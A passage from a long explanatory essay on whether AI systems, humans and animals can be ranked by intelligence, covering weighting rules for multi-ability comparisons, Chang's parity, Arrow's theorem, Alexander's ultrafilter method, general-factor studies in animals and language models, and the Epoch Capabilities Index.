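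The same point applies to the Nobel Prizes. Alice would also have won none, although her brain was normal. The count of seventy-seven to zero compares chimpanzees with people who have universities, laboratories and several centuries of chemistry to build on.

The difference between the brains still matters. Bob can learn from what earlier people discovered, but a chimpanzee with the same library can't, just as Yvain's dog can't learn from Clausewitz. Individual intelligence seems necessary for human success but far from sufficient, so an AI system somewhat more intelligent than any one person might have much less power than humanity as a whole.

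Grace gives the Manhattan Project as an example. It took a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. She also doubts that more intelligent beings usually dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants don't rule gnats, and people with an IQ of 130 earn more than people of average IQ, but only by very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year.

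Grace's evidence about incomes concerns fairly small differences between people, so it is weak evidence about a gap as wide as the one between people and dogs. The elephants are a better example, since they differ greatly from gnats and still don't control them. Grace also concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating, and so might be even more powerful than the usual argument assumes. But that power would depend partly on what people let them do, such as owning property or holding office.

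### Speed, memory and copying

Some would say that a machine whose only advantages are speed, memory and the ability to copy itself is better equipped than people but not more intelligent. Davis makes this point about speed. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything B can do but takes ten times as long. Chalmers likewise assumed in 2010 that speed alone doesn't make a system more intelligent.

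MIRI replies that saving time is the kind of ability that worries Bostrom. A machine that thought a million times as fast as a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. A slower thinker can't always compensate by taking longer. A player who needs ten times as long loses a timed chess game, and nobody lives long enough to finish ten thousand years of work.

Chalmers later found the line harder to draw. In his reply to commentators, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its methods were no better than ours. He suggests separating improvements in speed from improvements in methods as well as we can, then stipulating which count as "intelligence".

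By Grace's figures, the Manhattan Project took about 300,000 years of human work, if "several years" means three. One mind running a million times as fast as a human's could do that much thinking in less than four months. But much of the work was building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking alone doesn't speed up. MIRI similarly concedes that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, the time and materials needed to build it may matter more than how fast the machine thinks.

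With copying, the result depends on whom we compare the machine with, since a thousand copies working together might beat one engineer but not a thousand engineers. With memory, the result depends on whether the person may use a notebook. Each comparison has a definite answer once we say what equipment and how much time each side has. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean what a system can do, so all this equipment counts. Someone who means only the quality of each step of reasoning can leave it out and still agree about what the machine will achieve.

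### From chimpanzees to machines

We know that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees even though we have no exact scale, so we can sometimes rank two minds without being able to measure intelligence. But this is only one pair of species, and we learned about the gap by observing what both of them do. To show that a future machine will exceed us in the same way, we would need evidence about machines.

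Some of that evidence concerns the limits of brains. Kelly wondered whether human reasoning might already be close to the maximum. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to him, argues that many of our limits come from biology. A human head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain uses a great deal of energy, and neurons would fire at random if they were much smaller. Computers don't have these problems. The post adds that refusing to call people "smarter" than squirrels is not very reassuring, because some sets of cognitive skills, whatever we call them, could still let a machine change the world to suit its own values more effectively than people can.

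This gives us a reason to think machines can far exceed human abilities, but the room for improvement varies from task to task. Grace points out that some things, such as forks, are already nearly as good as they can be, and that chaos may prevent even a brilliant machine from forecasting the weather much further ahead than we do. She also notes that people will have their own AI tools, which could narrow the gap between them and an independent AI system. Chimpanzees had no comparable tools when humans overtook them.

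A machine could therefore be as far ahead of us in mathematics as we are ahead of chimpanzees, but only slightly ahead in medicine, where researchers testing a new drug still have to wait for patients to recover.

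## When a comparison on many abilities has a true answer

Machines are hardest to rank against people when they lead on some abilities and trail on others. Suppose a human scores 6 out of 10 on each of four abilities, and an AI system scores 9, 9, 5 and 2. With equal weights, the AI leads 6.25 to 6. If the first two abilities have weights of 0.2 each and the last two have weights of 0.3 each, the human leads 6 to 5.7. A stronger AI with scores of 9, 9, 7 and 7 beats the human under any weighting.

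The leads over the human show why. If the four weights are w₁ to w₄, then

AI's lead = 3w₁ + 3w₂ − w₃ − 4w₄

Stronger AI's lead = 3w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃ + w₄

Weights can't be negative, so the stronger AI's lead is always positive. The other AI's lead can be positive or negative, depending on the weight given to the last two abilities.

Changing the scale of one ability can also reverse which of the two has the higher average. If examiners mark the fourth ability out of 20 and leave the others out of 10, the human's score on it becomes 12 and the AI's becomes 4. With equal weights, the human then averages 7.5 and the AI 6.75. Adding or removing a few test questions can have the same effect. Suppose the first test has ten problems, and the AI solved three that the human didn't. If the examiners drop two of those three, the AI's score falls from 9 to 7 and its total from 25 to 23, below the human's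 24.

| Scoring method | Human | AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6 | 6.25 | 8 |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 6 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Equal weights, fourth ability out of 20 | 7.5 | 6.75 | 9.75 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 6 | 5.3 | 7.9 |

When comparing two systems, changing the scale for an ability has the same effect as changing its weight, because it only stretches or shrinks the gap between the systems on that ability. So a system that dominates the other still does after a change of scale, just as it does after a change of weight.

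### A rule for comparisons

These examples suggest that a comparison is determinately true if it holds on every admissible weighting, meaning every weighting that someone could reasonably use to measure intelligence. The same rule should cover scales and ways of combining scores, because changing them can also reverse a ranking.

Admissible models may give very different scores, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Models X and Y do, as long as they put the two systems in the same order. The rule also never ranks systems in a circle, because if A beats B and B beats C on every admissible weighting, then A beats C on every one.

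If each of the four abilities must have a weight between 0.23 and 0.27, the AI in the example is determinately ahead of the human. Widening the range to between 0.22 and 0.28 makes the answer indeterminate.

A purpose can narrow the range of weights. Suppose an employer is filling a job for which the first two abilities together must count for at least 0.6. Even if the fourth ability gets all the remaining weight, the AI still leads by 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2. The employer can truly say that the AI is better for the job without choosing exact weights.

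### Chimpanzees and flashed numerals

Humans and chimpanzees are a good test of the rule, because nearly everyone agrees that humans are more intelligent. That ranking would follow from dominance if people did at least as well as chimpanzees at everything. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported an apparent exception. Six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring, briefly saw numerals on a touchscreen. White squares then covered the numerals, and the chimpanzees had to touch the squares in numerical order. The young chimpanzees did better than human adults tested with the same apparatus and procedure. One of them, Ayumu, was very accurate even when the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds.

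Many people took this as proof that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins withdraws his earlier blog post that said so. He quotes Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson, who pointed out in *Science* in 2010 that Ayumu had practised a great deal and the people hadn't. In one later experiment, two people who practised the task matched Ayumu's accuracy. In another, two university students who practised did much better than him. Four people are too few to estimate the human average, but enough to show that humans can reach his level.

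Ayumu may not be typical of chimpanzees either. According to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, chimpanzees and people scored similarly overall in the series of tests. The task may also measure more than memory. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees made more errors with longer sequences even when the numerals stayed visible, so some of their errors came from difficulty ordering two-digit numbers.

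The 2007 experiment is therefore weak evidence that chimpanzees beat people at this kind of memory. Basing the ranking on dominance would still be risky, because a long enough list of abilities would probably include something chimpanzees do better.

Suppose their advantage at brief memory were real, and a chimpanzee scored 7 to a human's 6. Suppose also that the human scored 8 and the chimpanzee 2 on nine other abilities. These might include imitation and matching information across senses, two of the tasks at which chimpanzees did worse according to *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009). If brief memory has weight w, the human's lead is

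6(1 − w) − w = 6 − 7w

The chimpanzee ranks higher only if brief memory counts for more than six-sevenths (about 86 per cent) of the total. If such weightings are inadmissible, the human is determinately more intelligent.

We can exclude the weightings that rank the chimpanzee first because they give absurd results in other cases. Excluding them for that ranking alone would assume the answer. A camera that photographed the screen might score 10 for brief memory and zero for everything else. If brief memory counted for 86 per cent, the camera would score 8.6 overall and the human 6.3. This argument still relies on a judgement about a particular case, but the camera is a clearer case than the chimpanzee.

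A general limit is harder to state, because one ability can be split into several. If no ability could count for more than half, someone could still divide short-term memory into memory for numerals, letters, shapes and colours, and count each for 22 per cent. Together they would count for 88 per cent, though each would be within the limit. The limit would have to apply to related abilities together, so we would need to know which abilities are related.

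The limit may also be vague, but this doesn't always matter. Suppose it is unclear whether the limit for a single kind of ability is a third or a half. The human beats the chimpanzee under either limit, and the comparison with the AI that scores 9, 9, 5 and 2 is indeterminate under both.

### Chang on parity

The rule leaves open how the human and that AI compare when admissible weightings disagree. The philosopher Ruth Chang discusses a similar case in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), where she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither seems to have been more creative overall.

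Chang describes three common reactions to such cases. Epistemicists think that one of the two is better or they are equally good, even if nobody can find out which. On this view, "the AI is more intelligent than the human" is true or false, but we don't know which. Incomparabilists think that neither is better and they aren't equally good either, so no comparison holds between them and the sentence is false. Others think that it is indeterminate which relation holds, because words like "better" are vague, so the sentence is neither true nor false.

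The small-improvement argument is meant to show that two things can be unequal even when neither is better. In a version from an earlier work by Chang, someone judges that a career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than one as a lawyer. Adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary would slightly improve that career, but doesn't seem to make it better than the legal one. If the two careers had been equal, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other, so they weren't equal.

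The four-ability example has the same pattern. If engineers raise the AI's fourth score from 2 to 2.5, the improved AI scores higher than the original on every positive weighting. But it still scores lower than the human, 5.85 to 6, when the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. So this small improvement doesn't make the AI determinately more intelligent than the human.

Chang argues, against incomparabilists, that such pairs can still be comparable. She proposes a fourth relation, parity, that can hold when neither thing is better and they aren't equal. She supports this with the chaining argument, which starts with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer who is clearly less creative than Michelangelo. He is followed by a series of composers, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Mozart. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an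 incomparable one. Since Talentlessi is comparable with Michelangelo, she concludes that Mozart is too.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. In the numerical example, a small change can make a sharp difference. Suppose an AI scores 5, 5, 5 and 2, and its first score rises by a tenth of a point at a time. If every positive weighting is admissible, the human is determinately ahead until that score passes 6, after which the answer is indeterminate. Chang could reply that the pair is still comparable and this is where parity begins. But then the example doesn't settle whether to call the pair on a par, incomparable or a borderline case.

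Under the rule about weightings, we have to compare the two systems one weighting at a time, not by their ranges of scores. Across all weightings, the original AI's score can be anywhere from 2 to 9 and the improved AI's anywhere from 2.5 to 9. These ranges overlap almost completely, although the improved AI scores higher on every positive weighting. Chang also rejects the idea that parity is an overlap between ranges, arguing in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value can't represent parity.

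### The case that every comparison has an answer

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject both incomparability and parity. They argue that if two things are each at least as intelligent as themselves, then one of them is at least as intelligent as the other, and that the same principle holds for every comparative word. The condition excludes things to which the word doesn't apply. The square root of two isn't as tall as itself, because it has no height, so we don't have to say whether it is taller than the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, someone who denies that bacteria have any degree of intelligence could accept the principle without ranking them against a chess program.

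One argument for the principle comes from ordinary reasoning. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we conclude that Kyle's is better. This step seems valid whatever the papers are like. But if the papers could be incomparable, Taylor's might not be as good as Kyle's even though Kyle's isn't better. Dorr and colleagues argue that people who believe in incomparability have to explain why we all make this mistaken inference.

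Their other main argument uses a step that seems just as safe. If Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, then Kara is healthier than Sam. Likewise, an intelligent system is more intelligent than one that isn't intelligent. So if two systems are incomparable, either both are intelligent or neither is.

Suppose one human scores 6 on all four abilities and another scores 6.1. The AI that scores 9, 9, 5 and 2 beats both with equal weights and loses to both when the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. If this makes it incomparable with both humans, then either both humans are intelligent or neither is. We can repeat this with humans at 6.1 and 6.2, using an AI whose scores are all 0.1 higher, and continue up to humans who score 7 or down to humans who score 4. So a human who scores 7 on everything is intelligent only if one who scores 4 is too. But we could surely set a standard for "intelligent" that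 lies between them.

Someone who believes in incomparability could reply that an intelligent system isn't always more intelligent than one that isn't intelligent. Dorr and colleagues think this reply is too implausible to accept, because hardly anything about comparison seems more obvious than the principle it denies. This is a good argument against calling it simply false that at least one of the two systems is as intelligent as the other, but we can't use it to work out which is more intelligent.

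Dorr and colleagues think the answer to such a comparison is often vague. Comedy fans may say that George Carlin wasn't funnier than Richard Pryor, Pryor wasn't funnier than Carlin, and they weren't equally funny. People say of a man with thinning hair that he isn't bald, but he isn't not bald either. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, so they probably mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Dorr and colleagues suggest reading the remark about the comedians the same way. They also point out that the small-improvement argument would rule out many ordinary claims of equality. When a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, nobody objects that one more term of teaching would then have made either CV the better one.

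In 1975 Hans Kamp, a philosopher of language, discussed a case very close to the comparison of minds. In his example, which Dorr and colleagues quote, Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. Kamp thought that until someone decided how to weigh these abilities, it would not be true that either was cleverer. Ewan Klein, a linguist, later developed a theory in which "Smith is at least as clever as Jones" and "Jones is at least as clever as Smith" may each be neither true nor false, but the statement that joins them with "or" is always true.

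The rule about weightings gives the same result. Each weighting either ranks one of the human and the AI above the other or ties them, so on each weighting one is at least as intelligent as the other, but neither is ahead on every weighting. The small-improvement argument also fails, because on each weighting at least one of its premises is false. If the human and the original AI have different scores, one is more intelligent, contrary to the premise that neither is. If they have the same score, the improved AI is more intelligent than the human, contrary to the premise that it isn't.

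Chang objects to explaining these comparisons by vagueness. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the matter by choosing a definition, and nothing remains to find out. With two careers, she argues, a real question remains even after we choose. Dorr and colleagues reply that whether a single career is good is also vague, and that this question feels no different from the comparison. For intelligence, vagueness seems the better explanation. Once people know both systems' profiles and have agreed on a purpose, it is hard to see what fact about the systems they could still be missing. If they still disagree, as people do about careers, they disagree about how much weight to give each ability.

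### Treating abilities as voters

To average scores across abilities, we need to know how gaps on different abilities compare, such as whether three points in mathematics are worth as much as three in reading. If we know only which system is ahead on each ability, we could treat each ability's ranking of the systems as a vote and look for a fair way to combine the votes.

Majority voting can lead in a circle. Suppose three abilities rank systems A, B and C as follows:

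| Ability | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C |
| Reading | B | C | A |
| Planning | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of three abilities, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If "more intelligent" meant "better at most abilities", each system would be more intelligent than one of the others and less intelligent than the other.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Applied to abilities, his theorem concerns methods that turn any set of rankings of three or more systems into one overall ranking without circles or gaps. He asked for three further conditions:

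- **Unanimity:** if one system is ahead on every ability, it ranks higher overall.
- **Independence:** the order of two systems depends only on how each ability ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** no single ability decides every comparison regardless of the others.

With a finite number of abilities, no method can meet all these conditions.

A group of abilities is decisive if, whenever all of them rank one system above another, the overall ranking does too. By unanimity, all the abilities together are decisive. Suppose a decisive group of two or more abilities is split into two parts, P and Q. Suppose also that P ranks three systems A, B, C from best to worst, Q ranks them B, C, A, and all the other abilities rank them C, A, B. Since P and Q both rank B above C, B is above C overall. If A is at least level with B overall, then A is above C, although only P ranks them that way. Otherwise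 B is above A, although only Q ranks them that way. Either way, the overall ranking of one pair follows one part and goes against all the other abilities. Further steps, which use independence, show that this part is itself decisive. The splitting can therefore be repeated until the decisive group is a single ability, which is called a dictator.

Anyone who wants to rank systems has to give up one of Arrow's assumptions. They can drop the restriction to rankings and take an average, which also uses the size of each gap, but then a change of scale can reverse the result. They can use dominance and accept an incomplete ranking. Letting one ability decide everything is also consistent, though few people would accept the results.

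We could also give up independence, for example by giving a system two points for each ability on which it ranks first among three systems and one point for each on which it ranks second. Suppose we add a third system to the comparison between the human and the AI that scores 9, 9, 5 and 2. If the third system scores 7, 7, 1 and 1, the AI gets 6 points and the human gets 4. If it scores 1, 1, 5.5 and 4 instead, the human gets 6 and the AI gets 4. The order of the human and the AI would therefore depend on the third system's scores, even when their own scores stay the same.

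The theorem also assumes that any combination of rankings is possible. If abilities always ranked systems in nearly the same order, circles might never arise, and even a simple majority might work.

### Alexander's election with infinitely many voters

Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) uses environments rather than abilities as voters. Its agents and environments resemble those in Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, but are deterministic. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same amount.

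Alexander first shows why agents' intelligence should not be ranked on a single environment. If we record what any agent does in one environment, a second agent that ignores all input and replays the recording will earn exactly the same reward there. A ranking based on that environment alone would rate the two as equally intelligent.

With infinitely many environments, the comparison no longer has to depend on a single one. The splitting argument still works at every step, but it may never end. If the even-numbered environments are decisive, we can split them into those divisible by four and the rest, then split the decisive half again, and continue forever without reaching a single environment. Alexander uses a 1972 theorem by Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann, which shows that voting methods with infinitely many voters can satisfy both unanimity and independence without a dictator.

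Such a method needs a list of winning groups of environments. Mathematicians call the list an ultrafilter if it meets four requirements:

- The empty group doesn't win.
- Any group that contains a winning group also wins.
- The environments that two winning groups have in common also form a winning group.
- For every group, either it wins or the group of all the other environments does.

An ultrafilter specifies which groups of environments are decisive, and it is free if no single environment is decisive by itself. Given an ultrafilter, one agent is more intelligent than another if the environments where it earns more reward form a decisive group. The resulting order ranks every pair of agents, with ties allowed, and has no cycles.

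The size of a win makes no difference, so earning 10,000 more reward in an environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by noting that we could multiply all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 without otherwise changing the environment. His method therefore avoids the problem with scales that affects averages.

Alexander's method also avoids a strange result about teams. Suppose agent A earns rewards of 4 and 10 in two environments and agent B earns 10 and 4, so each averages 7, while agents C and D earn 5 in both. A team that uses A in the first environment and B in the second earns 4 in each, which is less than the 5 earned by a team of C and D, even though A and B have higher averages. Alexander proves that this can't happen with his method for teams that choose which member to use by whether their first observation is an even or an odd number.

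*Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the method for a similar reason. The method is mathematically easier to work with than Legg and Hutter's formula, which led to no results on the questions the paper studies.

But no program can carry out the comparison. It could check the results in only finitely many environments before answering, and under a free ultrafilter no finite group of environments can decide the ranking. If one could, we could keep splitting it until a single environment decided the ranking alone, which a free ultrafilter rules out. So an agent that loses in the first billion environments still ranks higher if it wins in all the rest. People will also only ever run finitely many tests, so the results alone could never determine the ranking.

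Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but, as Alexander explains, it is impossible to write down a complete example of one. Legg and Hutter's score is also uncomputable, but it depends mostly on simple environments, and Alexander accepts that it is the more tractable of the two.

The method also leaves a choice of ultrafilter. If one agent wins in all the even-numbered environments and another wins in all the odd-numbered ones, some free ultrafilters rank the first agent higher and others rank the second higher. Alexander accepts this, and suggests that different ultrafilters might measure different types of intelligence. The choice can also reflect attitudes to risk. An agent that stops once it has earned enough will miss some rewards but avoid later punishments, and whether it is more intelligent than one that carries on depends on how much we care about safety.

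Alexander says his method isn't really suited to humans. His agents follow a fixed rule and don't change from one environment to the next, whereas a chess player may improve from game to game.

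## Whether abilities rise together across species and machines

The choice of weights matters less if a system that is good at one thing is usually good at the rest. Imagine ten tests and two judges, one of whom averages the first five while the other averages the last five. How often they agree depends on how strongly the tests correlate. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. If all ten tests are unrelated, the judges will agree on which of two randomly chosen systems is better only half the time. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.3, they will agree about 74 per cent of the time, and if it is 0.8, about 90 per cent. (These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

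Even if no weighting of abilities is the right one, "more intelligent" could have a fairly definite meaning in practice, provided abilities rise and fall together.

### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, contributed to all the scores. The table gives invented correlations that fit his idea exactly.

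| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Suppose the hidden quantity correlates 0.9 with vocabulary, 0.8 with arithmetic, 0.7 with puzzles and 0.6 with memory. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their two numbers, so for vocabulary and arithmetic it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The square of each number is the share of the variation on that test that the hidden quantity accounts for. The squares average 57.5 per cent, so this table has a strong general factor, meaning a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation on many tests.

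Many studies calculate something slightly different, the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the total variation as possible, including variation that the tests don't share. For the table above it captures about 67 per cent. If n tests all have the same correlation r with one another, its share is

(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

Four unrelated tests would therefore still give 25 per cent. With five tests, an average correlation of 0.25, which is quite weak, gives a share of 40 per cent.

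Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share for human tests at 40 to 60 per cent. He distinguishes the statistical fact from the theory that one capacity causes it. Spearman believed in such a cause and called it "mental energy". Others have explained the correlations without a single cause. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, so that any two tests overlap. Alternatively, different abilities may help one another develop, as reading builds vocabulary.

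Ranking people doesn't require knowing which explanation is right, because their abilities correlate either way. But the explanation matters for a new kind of system, which may lack whatever produces the correlations in people.

### Dogs, pigeons and mice

Biologists have looked for a general factor in animals by giving many individuals of one species the same set of tasks. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, they have reported one in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds, and it typically accounts for around 40 per cent of the variation. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) added pigeons to these species in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. They chose pigeons partly because researchers often give pigeons and primates similar tasks.

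Much of this evidence is weak. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, points out that researchers often test fewer than 20 animals. In three earlier studies it cites, 6, 8 and 12 of the 15 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. With 20 animals, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so chance could easily produce correlations this weak. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* finds a common factor in dogs but calls it "presently only a statistical construct", which needs further checks before anyone treats it as general intelligence.

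The general factor may also have different causes in different species. *Intra-individual variation* mentions a proposal that animals rely more on learning by association in such tests, whereas people are more likely to work out rules. Even if dogs and crows each had a strong general factor, we could use it only to rank animals within a species, not to compare a dog with a crow.

### Comparing species with one another

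Ranking species requires giving the same tasks to many of them. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a 2014 study in which Evan MacLean and his colleagues used two tasks to test 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it. The animal made an error if it searched in the old place. In the other, it learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get food. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal made an error if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

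Absolute brain volume best predicted the species' results. If that held across many abilities and all kinds of animals, it would support something close to a single scale of intelligence, with brain volume as a rough guide to a species' place on it.

Later work makes this doubtful. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* notes that MacLean's sample was mostly primates and other mammals, with very few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports tests of more birds, in which these three species did about as well as great apes, although their brains are much smaller.

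*Self-control has a social role in primates* re-examines MacLean's task with the moved food. Monkeys and apes were the only group that did better than chance, and brain size predicted results among them but not among other mammals. The analysis included only three bird species, so it is poor evidence about birds in general. But it suggests that a relationship found among monkeys and apes may not extend to more distantly related animals.

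The two tasks also measure a narrow ability. Holding back a useless movement is much less demanding than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Parrots do poorly on the cylinder task, but *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that they do well when they have to wait for a better reward. Either parrots are better at waiting than at holding back a movement, or one of the tests doesn't suit them. The paper's title raises the second possibility about the cylinder task.

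Simon Reader and Kevin Laland compared primate species by what they do in the wild, using published reports of primates inventing new behaviours, using tools and learning from one another. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that the three measures correlated positively across primates. However, chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys accounted for 96 per cent of the recorded cases of tool use. A few exceptional groups can produce a strong correlation even if the abilities are unrelated in all the others.

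Broader sets of tests have given less support to a single dimension. *A Modular Mind?* cites a comparison of long-tailed macaques and olive baboons in which the species differed on particular kinds of task in a way that a general factor couldn't explain. It also cites a study by Esther Herrmann and her colleagues in which one factor was not enough to explain the differences among chimpanzees.

Herrmann's team compared chimpanzees and orangutans with children aged two and a half. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the children and the chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, performed very similarly on tasks about the physical world. The children did much better on tasks about other individuals. The abilities didn't rise together, but the two groups are still easy to rank. If the children were exactly level with the chimpanzees on the physical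 tasks, they would dominate them, because they did better on the social ones.

A general factor therefore helps with ranking but is not necessary. The animal studies give some support for such a factor within species and among related primates, but much less across animals as different as crows and apes.

### How much one dimension explains in language models

AI researchers can run the same analysis by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, as the tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 versions of recent models that all had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Scores on every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a similar analysis of more models, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) examines six areas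 of creative work. The table gives their results along with Krakauer's.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |

These shares are much higher than the 40 to 60 per cent for people, but part of the reason is progress over time. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size would correlate with reading scores, because older children have larger feet and read better. Similarly, newer language models tend to do better than older ones across many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that benchmarks will tend to correlate more strongly for this reason when the models tested have a wide range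 of release dates.

Krakauer adjusted for release date by subtracting the score it predicted for each model. All the correlations stayed positive, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu made a similar adjustment but counted only the variation that the benchmarks share. The main factor's share of that shared variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but with so few models, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

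We should not make the adjustment when comparing a new model with one from three years ago, because the improvement over time is real. For two models released in the same month, the adjusted figures are a better guide to whether different weightings will agree.

Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions there are, partly because they use different rules to decide how many factors to keep. According to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, whereas an earlier study by Ryan Burnell and others found three. Zhu mentions another study that found eight. The results are less different than they look, because Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with the reasoning factor and 0.43 with the language modelling factor, so there could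 be a more general factor behind them.

Zhu tested how much a single number leaves out by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting models' scores on it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a model's average on the others explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. This small gain disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

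Krakauer makes a stronger claim about specialisation. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations among his five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But removing the component would produce most of this pattern even if no model had specialised. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the first component, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above average on one benchmark has to be below average on others. If the remaining scores vary equally on each benchmark, their average correlation must be about −0.25.

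In the remaining correlations, competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), as was school arithmetic with programming (0.53), but school arithmetic was negatively correlated with graduate-level science (−0.80). Krakauer also finds a weaker general factor among the newest models in his data, accounting for 64 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks, but he had only four such models. Some of those benchmarks were also becoming too easy, so there was little variation in scores to correlate.

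### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns these correlations into a ranking. As Epoch AI explained in June 2026, it combined scores from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so the index links models through the tests they have in common. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

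Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

To see how the linking works, suppose models A and B score 50 and 88 per cent on an easy benchmark, and models B and C score 12 and 50 per cent on a hard one. If s is 0.1 for both benchmarks, B is about 20 points above A and C is about 20 points above B, so C is about 40 points above A, although they never took the same test. This assumes that both benchmarks measure the same kind of capability. If B were unusually good at the subject of the hard benchmark, that benchmark would look easier than it is, and C's estimated capability would be too low.

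Epoch AI fixed the scale using two older models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like the Celsius scale, it has an arbitrary zero, but Epoch intends the units to be equal, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index began, a 5-point rise roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

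Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It beat the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 5 points, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Epoch had also just changed its statistical method to estimate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gave GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These percentages reflect uncertainty about where the models belong on the index. They don't measure how many reasonable weightings would put Astra first, because Epoch assumes a single scale when calculating them.

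The index also gives low scores to highly specialised models, even if they are very capable in their own field. This is sensible for a measure of general capability, but it is a decision about what to count.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in the data behind the index. The first component captured about half the variation, less than in the other studies, perhaps because Epoch used more varied benchmarks. The second was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at working through long tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so a colleague of the post's author suggested that the dimension was simply "Claude".

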